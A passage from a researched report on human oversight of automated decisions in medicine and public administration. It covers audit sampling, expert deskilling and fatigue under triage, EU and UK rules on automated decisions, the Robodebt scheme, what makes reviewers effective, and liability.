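But a doctor who approves every case may not catch the rare error either, since people are poor at watching for faults that hardly ever occur. Suppose the software makes one grave error in 10,000 renewals, a reviewer notices half of these errors, and each review takes two minutes. Doctors would then spend about 670 hours to prevent one grave error. If the drugs in 5% of renewals accounted for 80% of the grave errors, reviewing only those renewals would take about 42 hours per error prevented. The possibility of disaster is therefore a good reason to have doctors review renewals of dangerous drugs,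 as Utah's office proposed for patients with signs of bleeding, but a much weaker reason to have them review renewals of vitamins.

### The same mistake thousands of times

When many doctors decide separately, their errors are scattered, whereas a software fault affects every patient it applies to. Suppose each of 10,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the number of wrong decisions will almost always be between 70 and 130. If the decisions all come from one program with a 1% chance of a fault that affects everyone, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

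Real faults usually affect a smaller group, such as everyone who takes a particular pair of drugs, but they can still do more damage than the average suggests. The same patient may get the same wrong answer at every renewal, and a second opinion from another clinic won't help if that clinic uses the same software. Allegheny County's child-welfare tool had this kind of shared fault, but the screeners could catch some of the errors.

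Many doctors can make the same mistake, just as an algorithm can repeat one across patients, and breast cancer surgeons once did. A software company can correct a fault for every patient within a day of finding it, while a profession may take years to change its habits. A software fault is therefore dangerous mostly before anyone finds it.

### Performance after deployment

Software that was accurate in testing may not stay accurate, for example if a regulator issues a warning about a drug or different patients start to use the service. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that autonomous eye screening gains speed and access by giving up continual feedback from clinicians.

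Companies also change the product. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since doctors had found some of its hand-overs too cautious. That might spare patients needless consultations, but the five-month results are from the more cautious version. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted system without the original level of scrutiny. A company should have to repeat the first phase of checks after any change that lets the software approve more cases.

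### What audits and hand-overs can catch

A random audit works well for common errors. In the retinal example, about 4% of the patients the software cleared had the disease, so carefully re-examining 200 cleared patients should find about eight cases. If the clinic found 20, it would know that something had changed.

Rare errors can escape an audit for months. Suppose a pharmacy service renews 5,000 prescriptions a month and doctors review a random 5% of them. A new fault that harms one patient in 1,000 would affect five people a month, but the monthly sample of 250 would have only a 22% chance of including any of them. On average, doctors would take four or five months to find the first case, and the fault would have harmed more than 20 people by then. A 10% sample would shorten the wait to about two and a half months. Sampling riskier drugs more heavily would help if the fault involved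 one of them.

Auditors also need better information than the software had. A doctor who rereads the chatbot's conversation can see that it misapplied a guideline, but can't see that the patient's kidneys are failing if nobody asked about them. A second person grading the same retinal photograph will miss swelling that only a scan would show. An audit should include some independent evidence, such as a scan, a blood test or a phone call to the patient.

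Automatic hand-over can catch problems before the decision takes effect, but only those the software can recognise, such as a blurred photograph, two different doses on record or a patient who reports bleeding. It does nothing when the software is confident but wrong. In Utah it also relies on patients to report new symptoms, and they may not know that a symptom matters or may keep quiet about it because they want the drug. To find the cases it misses, the state would have to link the renewals to later hospital admissions and deaths, and compare the patients with similar people whose doctors renewed the same drugs.

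## What happens to experts who are left with the hard cases?

When software handles the easy cases alone, people get the rest. Deferral rules, which decide which cases go to people, usually assume that those people are still as accurate as when they were measured, often while they still saw every kind of case. Suppose an algorithm reads 80% of a group of difficult scans correctly, and radiologists read 85% correctly when they were measured. Sending the group to radiologists should produce 50 more correct answers per 1,000 scans. But if months of reading only difficult scans lower the radiologists' accuracy to 78%, sending them the group produces 20 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than using the algorithm, and the hospital won't find out unless it measures their accuracy again.

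### Loss of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge described industrial plants where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Physical skills fade without use, and people find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom need, so a once-skilled operator could be a beginner again when they had to take over. A takeover also calls for more skill than ordinary work, since it usually means that something unusual has happened.

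The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without the software in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

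The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with the software. Busier doctors or different patients could explain part of the result. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect how much they find. The number of advanced adenomas (the more worrying kind) found per examination hardly changed.

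These doctors still performed every colonoscopy themselves, and did almost half of the procedures without the software. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software's marks and concentrated less without them. The study is therefore better evidence about habits of attention than about skills that fade through disuse. Triage takes cases away from experts altogether, so it could have a different effect.

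A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI polyp-detection software (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before the software was introduced, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. None of these differences was statistically significant.

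Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, and may never have come to depend on it.

### Fatigue

Removing the easy cases makes each remaining hour of work more demanding. In the German breast screening study, Eisemann and colleagues found that radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. Leaving those tagged as normal unread would therefore cut the number of readings by 56.7% but reading time by only about 43%. A radiologist who filled the same hours with the remaining mammograms would read 76% more of them than before.

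Radiologists seem to make more errors when they are tired or rushed. The review *The ins and outs of errors in oncology imaging* cites an estimate that doubling the reading rate raises the risk of missing something by 25%. When 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops, specificity was 82.7% in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites the workshop study as a reason to let deferral rules change during the day. However, neither finding shows that difficult cases tire people faster than a normal mixture does. In an experiment by Hemmer and others, participants were more satisfied and more confident in their abilities with deferred cases than with randomly chosen ones, which is some evidence that people like the arrangement.

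Researchers have begun to design deferral systems that account for experts' fatigue, but have tested them mostly on simulated people. The system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* counts how many cases the expert has handled in a session. The simulated expert's accuracy rises briefly during a warm-up period and then falls. For slides of colon tissue, it starts at 80–90%, peaks at 90–100% and can fall to 60–70%. The system beat methods that assume constant accuracy, whatever share of cases the software handled. But the simulation treats every case as equally tiring, so it can't show whether a day of hard cases reduces accuracy more than an ordinary day.

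Mou and colleagues instead let the system learn how an expert's accuracy usually changes over a session, and update its estimate from the expert's recent results. They tested this on everyday pictures with simulated experts whose accuracy followed that of three real people. The combined accuracy of software and expert was 0.9 to 3.3 percentage points higher than with an ordinary deferral rule. When the researchers replayed the three people's actual answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest could be due to chance. Those people had labelled their pictures without any deferral system, so even the replay can't show how being sent only selected cases would have changed their answers. For chest X-rays, the researchers simulated a radiologist's working week and exaggerated the decline in accuracy to make differences between methods easier to see.

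### A different mix of cases

Experts also adjust to how often they see disease. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work than in this second reading, where half the cases had cancer.

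Triage might help radiologists notice cancers by removing healthy women's scans, which makes cancer more common among the scans that remain, but in breast screening the increase would be small. More than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. If 6 women in 1,000 have cancer and software removes 57% of the scans without removing any cancers, the rate among the rest rises only to 14 in 1,000.

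Other deferral rules can change the mix of cases much more. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of rule on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the rules deferred about 10% of all X-rays, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. The condition was about four or five times as common among the deferred X-rays as in the whole collection.

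Pesenti and colleagues then tested how a lopsided mixture affects people. They asked 226 online participants to sort 150 images of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. For some participants the two types were equally common, while for others 90% of the images were of one type. People recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when the types were balanced, but only 62% when 90% were smooth. They also recognised a smaller share of the non-smooth galaxies when that type was the common one.

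This is the opposite of the mammogram result, where radiologists missed the rare type. One possible reason is that radiologists know cancer is rare, whereas these participants were not told the mixture and received no feedback. They may have expected a roughly even split and doubted themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more likely to be wrong, which fits this explanation, but the researchers call that analysis exploratory. Tiredness is unlikely to explain the result, because accuracy did not fall over the session. Telling experts what mixture to expect would be a simple precaution, but the experiment did not test it, and its participants were not professionals.

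### Trainees who never see ordinary cases

Experienced radiologists who receive only difficult scans have at least read thousands of ordinary ones. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were "riding on their skills" from years of manual control, and that later generations would not have those skills. People develop practical knowledge by using it and getting feedback, and they will not understand or remember much of what they are taught only in a classroom.

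Trainees may not learn from software what they would have learned from practice. In the Norwegian trial, the seven less experienced doctors found larger polyps in 31.9% of patients before the software was introduced and 39.5% with it. After it was removed, they found them in 36.3%, which was no better than at the start once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of these doctors performed few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest lasting benefit. The doctors also examined every patient themselves, so they may have kept learning.

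Triage could slow training by reducing the number of cases trainees see. Pedersen and colleagues cite research suggesting that trainees need 325 colonoscopies in men and 539 in women to reach an adequate detection rate. Suppose a trainee needs to read 500 scans and would normally do so in six months, but software now handles 80% of the department's scans. If the trainee's share of the remaining work stays the same, reaching 500 will take two and a half years. Difficult scans may teach more than easy ones, but a trainee who rarely sees a healthy patient has little chance to learn how much healthy patients vary.

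### The missing records

Because experts no longer read the automated cases, the hospital can measure their accuracy only on deferred cases, which are harder. Radiologists who are right about 85% of deferred scans might be right about 98% of the others. A system that used the 85% figure for every scan would defer too few, and would then collect even fewer expert answers for correcting that estimate. Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers also can't detect when a tired expert has recovered.

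Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, studied systems that keep learning while they operate but find out only whether the chosen answer was right. Their method makes a small share of choices at random. They proved that the system's total shortfall, compared with the best rule of the same type chosen in hindsight, grows at most in proportion to *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of cases. The guaranteed limit on the average shortfall per case therefore halves only when the number of cases grows eightfold. The method sometimes picks the diagnosis itself at random, which no hospital could allow, but a hospital can choose at random which cases an expert will also read.

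Experts' recent results can also be a misleading baseline if the software has changed how they work. In the Polish study, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients with the software and 22.4% without it during the same months, which looks like a benefit. But they had found them in 28.4% before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some trials may have overstated the benefits of such software for this reason. Zhou replies that this depends on whether the doctors in those trials had already been using the software. A hospital can get a more reliable baseline by measuring its experts' performance before it introduces any software.

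### What a random share costs

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans a month. Software normally decides the 8,000 easy ones and defers the 2,000 hard ones to radiologists, but the hospital also sends radiologists a random share of the easy ones. The software gets 1% of easy scans wrong, while radiologists would get 2% wrong. An easy scan takes 40 seconds to read and a hard one 70 seconds, so the hard scans take 39 hours a month. The table shows the reading time and errors that the random share adds each month if the radiologists' answers take effect.

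| Share of easy scans sent | Number sent | Extra reading time | Extra errors | Easy scans as a share of radiologists' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 hours | 0 | 0% |
| 5% | 400 | 4.4 hours | 4 | 17% |
| 25% | 2,000 | 22 hours | 20 | 50% |

Automating all the easy scans saves 89 hours, so leaving 5% of them with radiologists would reduce the saving by about 4.5 hours. The hospital can avoid most of the extra errors by having the software assess the 400 scans too and asking a second radiologist to settle disagreements. If each scan needs only a yes or no, either the first radiologist or the software is right whenever they disagree. Scans that both get wrong add the same number of errors to each, so the hospital can tell from the disagreements alone which makes fewer errors. In this example there would be at most 12 disagreements a month.

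In an average month, the sample would contain eight errors by the radiologists and four by the software, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over a year the totals would be 96 and 48, a large enough difference to show that the software is better on these scans. The sample would be much less useful for judging individual radiologists, because ten of them sharing the work would each make only about ten errors a year on these scans.

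Sending back 5% of the easy scans is therefore useful for measurement but does little to keep the radiologists in practice. Easy scans made up 80% of their work before automation and would now make up 17%. The hospital would need to send back a quarter of the easy scans to raise that to half. It should also mix them in without a label, since a radiologist who knew the software had classified a scan as easy might read it less carefully.

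### Practice sets, rotation and retesting

A random share of cases reveals little about rare diseases such as breast cancer, but a practice set with known answers can include as many cancers as the hospital likes. Reading 100 such cases a year at a minute each would take a radiologist less than two hours, though someone has to collect the cases and check the answers. The mammography experiment suggests that radiologists would do better in a session where half the images show cancer than in their daily work. To measure everyday performance, a hospital would therefore have to slip the cases into routine work, as Evans and colleagues did, and make sure nobody acts on the results. Practice sets also can't prepare people for unknown problems, so Bainbridge recommended simulators to teach general strategies.

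Bainbridge also suggested giving operators direct control for a short period in every shift. A hospital could have each radiologist read an unfiltered list one day in ten, which would give trainees ordinary cases and experienced staff a break from difficult ones. Each easy scan would take as long to read as it would under random routing. But the Polish doctors already alternated between days with and without software, and their detection rate without it still fell. If the software caused that fall, regular days without it were not enough to prevent it.

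Whichever remedy it chooses, the hospital needs to keep measuring experts' accuracy on the deferred cases, because the deferral rule depends on it. Tiredness can change that accuracy within hours, and loss of practice can change it over months, so a yearly test would catch only the loss of practice. More frequent records would help the system adapt, but managers could also use them to monitor individual staff. Mou and colleagues recommend using these records only to decide which cases to defer.

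## Does a legal duty of human review protect the people affected?

Before a hospital or public agency leaves some cases to software, it has to check whether the law allows that. Many laws require a person to take part in an algorithm's decisions, or let the people affected demand a review afterwards. A review can help them only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and has the power to correct it.

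### Which decisions need a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in principle forbids institutions from letting software alone make decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. An institution that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

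Article 22 therefore permits triage only if an exception covers the cases that software decides alone. A bank might rely on the contract exception for simple loan applications. A clinic has fewer options because it uses health data, for which it also needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

A decision can fall under Article 22 even when a person issues the final answer. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the case of a woman who was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA described its scoring method to her in broad terms but kept the details secret, and argued that lenders made the decisions. The German court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was low. The CJEU held that when a lender "draws strongly"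 on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise people could be left without an explanation, because the lender could not explain a score it had not calculated and the agency would not have to.

Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's account of how lenders behave. The score would presumably count as the decision if a bank's staff refused 98 of every 100 low-scoring applicants, but not if they studied each applicant's accounts and refused only 60. The judgment gives no figure for the cases in between.

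Article 22 may soon change, because the European Commission proposed to rewrite it in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a compromise text from April that keeps the prohibition but makes the contract exception easier to use, so that a lender could rely on it even if its staff could make the same decision. The member states agreed their negotiating position in October, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own, so the existing Article 22 remains in force.

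The EU's AI Act regulates the software as well as its use. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the Act's rule on human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk systems ("providers") must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice faults, stay aware of automation bias, reverse the system's outputs and stop it.

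Article 14 does not require a person to approve each result, so it permits triage. The only exception is for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. Two competent people must separately confirm each match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing and border control.

These duties do not apply yet. An amending law postponed them because the technical standards were late. Cooley reports that this law came into force on 27 July 2026. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) lists a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, including credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. The date is 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, which included most diagnostic software under the Act as adopted in 2024.

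Britain has moved further from prohibiting automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed institutions to automate most significant decisions about people, provided they tell those affected and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British lender can therefore use triage without first finding an exception. Automated decisions that use health data or other sensitive information still need either explicit consent, or a substantial public interest together with a contract or law.

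Under the British law, a decision is solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it, so a token signature doesn't count as human involvement. The test is weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions are entirely automated only if nobody had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. An unused veto could therefore be enough to keep a decision out of that category.

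California has a narrower rule for health insurers. Since January 2025, the Physicians Make Decisions Act has barred software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician or other competent professional must make that judgement after considering the patient's history and circumstances. The ban covers only unfavourable results, which leaves room for software to approve requests alone while people decide the rest, though the Act also reserves any "determination of medical necessity" to professionals, which could be read to include approvals. The Act does not protect people in health plans that employers fund themselves, because federal law governs those.

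### Reviewers who cannot do the job

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some call for officials to use their own discretion, and some require human involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring it can then legitimise a faulty tool, because a government can answer complaints by pointing to the tool's human supervisor.

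In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of a risk score from COMPAS, a tool whose workings are secret, in sentencing him. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using such scores as long as the score did not determine the sentence and came with written warnings about its limits. The court relied on judges' discretion to address doubts about the tool, but a judge who can't see how the score works has little basis for deciding how far to discount it.

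The evidence on Green's first point is strong but not uniform. Most of the bail judges who overrode a risk score did worse than the score, and radiologists gained nothing on average from seeing an algorithm's predictions. But the child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County caught many of their tool's mistakes, partly because they had their own access to the facts. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is appropriate and that people can oversee it as planned, and then to let the public debate the evidence. This would take time, and people may be more careful in an experiment than at work, but testing its reviewers would give an agency some reason to rely on them.

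Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price explain in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) why lawmakers make this mistake. They call it the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists, such as Fitts's, of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Lawmakers see that algorithms handle unusual cases badly and that people handle them well, so they add a person but neglect what that person needs to do the job. An official who sees only a score and has 30 seconds for each case can't provide the flexibility that lawmakers added them to provide.

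Crootof and colleagues propose that lawmakers regulate the person and the machine as one system. In nuclear power, one of their case studies, American regulators require a human operator in a reactor's control room, and they also license the operators, set minimum staffing and review the design of the controls.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act partly addresses this problem by requiring providers to make human oversight possible. However, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that its focus on providers does not adequately address how design and context cause automation bias. For example, a provider could clearly warn a hospital about over-reliance, and the hospital could still give each doctor 400 results a day to check. The Act separately requires the hospital to assign competent people and support them. But the provider's duty to enable doctors to be aware of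 the bias is hard to enforce, because a doctor can know about the bias and still have it.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how to check whether oversight meets the Act's requirements. A regulator could check for features such as a stop button and a training course, which is cheap but doesn't show whether people notice errors. Testing the reviewers on real or planted errors would show that, but would cost more. Most of the standards that should settle such questions are unfinished. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management.

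### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency removes human checks, and why restoring them may not be enough. It ran from 2015 to 2019 and produced the debt notices described earlier, which treated uneven income as if it were even. The welfare agency's software averaged yearly income figures from tax records over the period of employment on record, often the whole year, and the agency compared the results with the fortnightly income that recipients had reported.

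In the earlier example, someone earns 26,000 dollars in half a year and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. A simplified benefit might be 600 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above 100.

| Each fortnight on benefits | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $600 | $150 |
| Benefit paid | $600 | $600 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |

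The person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. The averaged figures produce a debt of 450 dollars for each of 13 fortnights, or 5,850 dollars in total. The agency also added a 10% recovery fee to many debts, which would bring this one to 6,435 dollars.

The agency had used averaging before, but staff had examined the cases. They picked out the more serious mismatches and could ask recipients or employers for payslips. Under Robodebt, the system sent recipients a letter asking them to confirm or correct their income online. If they didn't reply or couldn't supply the details, it used the average and raised a debt without an officer having to investigate. The agency had reviewed about 20,000 cases a year, and at its busiest the new scheme began about that many each week.

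The agency also shifted the burden of proof to recipients, who had to show that they did not owe money, sometimes with payslips from five or more years earlier. Some letters went to old addresses, so those recipients first heard of a debt from a debt collector. People who had moved often or worked for several employers had the most trouble finding the records, and they were also the most likely to have uneven incomes.

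In 2021 the Federal Court approved the settlement of a class action. The government had claimed, without a lawful basis, at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. It agreed to refund what it had collected, drop the remaining claims and pay A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million.

The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts based on averaging alone. The commission found that officials went ahead without resolving this and later misled the ombudsman who investigated. It also heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the agency pursued them for debts. It made 57 recommendations,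 including that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, open the underlying rules to independent experts, and give people a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

### A faulty rule is not a weak prediction

Robodebt's software carried out its calculation correctly, but it was the wrong calculation, so the problem was not that the software predicted less accurately than an expert. The law based the benefit on what people had earned in each fortnight, and no improvement in the software could recover those amounts from a yearly total.

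The errors also followed a pattern. People tend to claim benefits when they earn little, so averaging moves income from the months when they were working into the months when they were claiming, which tends to produce debts that they don't owe. Anyone who understands the rule can describe beforehand the group it will fail. With a retinal algorithm that misses 4% of disease, nobody can identify the missed patients in advance, but a clinic can lower the threshold to catch more of them.

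A clinic may accept missing some disease so that it can screen more people. An agency cannot make a similar choice about debts, because a calculation that is right for most people does not create a debt for someone who owes nothing. Averaging would have been defensible if the agency had used it only to choose which records its staff should examine. A false alarm would then have taken some of an officer's time and caused the recipient some inconvenience.

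Whether human review would have helped depended on what the officer checked. An officer with the payslips would have seen that the debt in the example was zero, but one who checked only the sums would have approved the debt of 5,850 dollars. An audit that compared the software with officers who checked only the sums would have found almost perfect agreement. Correcting one debt at a time also leaves the rule in place. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases in 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish those decisions, and the scheme continued for more than two years.

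To protect people from a faulty rule, someone must check it against the law before the agency uses it. Successful appeals can give early warning of a fault, so they must be reported to someone who can suspend the rule. If 200 people challenge their debts and 150 win for the same reason, the agency should stop issuing such debts, even if those 150 are a small share of everyone who received one.

### What accuracy studies leave out

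Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides reducing errors. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles a person might have in an algorithmic decision system, including correcting mistakes, giving reasons for a decision, respecting the dignity of the person affected, and ensuring that somebody is accountable. Experiments on assisted decisions measure accuracy, so they would show no benefit from a reviewer who listened to an applicant, explained a refusal and left it unchanged.

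These benefits can be real. Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their views of the police and courts depended heavily on whether they thought officials had treated them fairly, not only on whether they got the result they wanted. The philosophical right to reasons also supports providing someone who can explain a decision.

But most of these purposes don't require a person to approve every case. Loan applicants rarely need a hearing unless they are rejected, when they need a person who will listen and can change the result. An official who signs without reading the file gives the applicant neither dignity nor an explanation, but does give people someone to blame. That can look like accountability even if the people who chose the software are not held responsible.

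A right to appeal isn't enough either, because it helps only those who use it. Suppose software wrongly refuses 500 people, 10% of them appeal, and every appeal succeeds. The other 450 people are still wrongly refused. Those who don't appeal may be ill, poor or unsure of their rights, or may assume the computer is correct. An institution that relies on appeals should therefore also have someone independently examine a random sample of uncontested refusals.

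### What makes review real

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, issued draft guidance on automated decisions in March 2026. Under the draft, according to the law firm Stevens & Bolton, the reviewer must have real authority, understand the basis of the algorithm's output and be able to challenge or override it. Many institutions don't seem to meet that standard. The ICO spoke with 30 employers about their recruitment tools and concluded that many "are likely relying on solely automated decisions" (quoted by Chambers). Many of the employers had described their tools as decision support, according to Inside Privacy. The ICO's impact assessment (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

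The most obvious thing reviewers need is time. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system had found that the treatments didn't match the diagnoses Cigna would pay for, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software that helped it pay doctors faster. A licensed physician had nominally made each decision, so California's requirement to consider the patient's own circumstances matters more than its requirement of a licence. An institution can easily calculate how much time its own reviewers have. For example, a reviewer with 400 cases in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, including the time it takes to open the file.

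Reviewers also need information that the algorithm did not have or might have misread. For a debt notice, that means payslips, and for a prescription renewal, it might mean a recent blood test. A reviewer who sees only the algorithm's inputs can still notice a typing error but will usually have no reason to disagree with the result.

Reviewers' authority to overrule an algorithm depends on what happens to them when they use it. In Poland, job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found in 2015 that they did so in fewer than one case in 100. Lack of time and fear of having to justify a change to supervisors seem to have been among the reasons. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a page of explanation,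 staff have a reason to accept it even when they disagree. An institution could ask for a short reason for either choice, or sometimes ask staff to explain why they agreed.

Finally, the institution should record how often reviewers override the algorithm and what happens afterwards. The override rate alone can mislead. Suppose an algorithm makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 30.

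| | Errors corrected | Correct answers overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 25 | 5 | 30 |
| Reviewer B | 5 | 25 | 70 |

Two reviewers can each override 3% of an algorithm's decisions, with one removing 20 errors and the other adding 20. A very low override rate is a warning sign if the algorithm is known to make many mistakes, as with the prisoner ratings in Catalonia that officials almost never changed, but it is less worrying if the algorithm is nearly always right. To check whether reviewers catch errors, an institution can have someone else decide a sample of cases independently, or include cases with known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch almost none, the institution should change their working conditions or stop presenting their approval as a safeguard.

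### Who is liable?

A legal duty to involve a person usually doesn't settle who pays when a decision causes harm. Liability varies by country and type of decision, and courts have ruled on few cases involving modern AI.

If the algorithm decides alone, no professional has judged the case, so a claim will usually be against the institution or the software's manufacturer. The institution may be liable for choosing unsuitable software, using it for the wrong patients or ignoring signs of failure. Under a revised EU directive on product liability, software counts as a product, and people injured by a defective product can claim from the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for a wrongly refused loan or benefit. Someone wrongly refused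 either would have to rely on other law, such as the GDPR's right to compensation. The European Commission proposed rules to make it easier to sue over harm caused by AI, but withdrew them in 2025.

An expert who follows an algorithm's wrong recommendation can still be liable. Courts generally ask whether a competent professional would have done the same, and the software's recommendation is not a complete defence. In medicine, the hospital and the software's manufacturer may share the liability. Liability can be unfair to a reviewer who had no realistic chance of finding the error. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a failure of the whole system, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

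When an expert wrongly overrides an algorithm, the record of the algorithm's advice becomes evidence against the expert. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 US adults to act as jurors in invented cases in which a radiologist had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed, about 73% sided with the patient if AI had detected it, compared with 56% if no AI had been involved. Jurors were less inclined to blame the radiologist if they also learned how often the AI raised false alarms.

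The standard of care can push doctors in the other direction. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that doctors are safest legally when they give the usual treatment, which encourages them to follow an algorithm only when it confirms what they would have done anyway. An algorithm that recommended a better but unusual treatment would then make little difference. In an experiment with 2,000 US adults, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found that potential jurors judged doctors more favourably for accepting AI advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. Doctors gained no similar advantage from rejecting advice to give unusual care.

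Fear of liability can therefore make reviewers defer too much or too little, for reasons unrelated to the patient. An institution can reduce this pressure by agreeing in advance to cover experts who examine a case properly and record why they followed or rejected the advice. It should also settle by contract what the manufacturer will pay for, which Utah's officials had to raise with the company behind the prescription pilot. This contract matters more when software triages scans, because a patient whose disease it missed has no doctor to sue if no doctor saw the scan.
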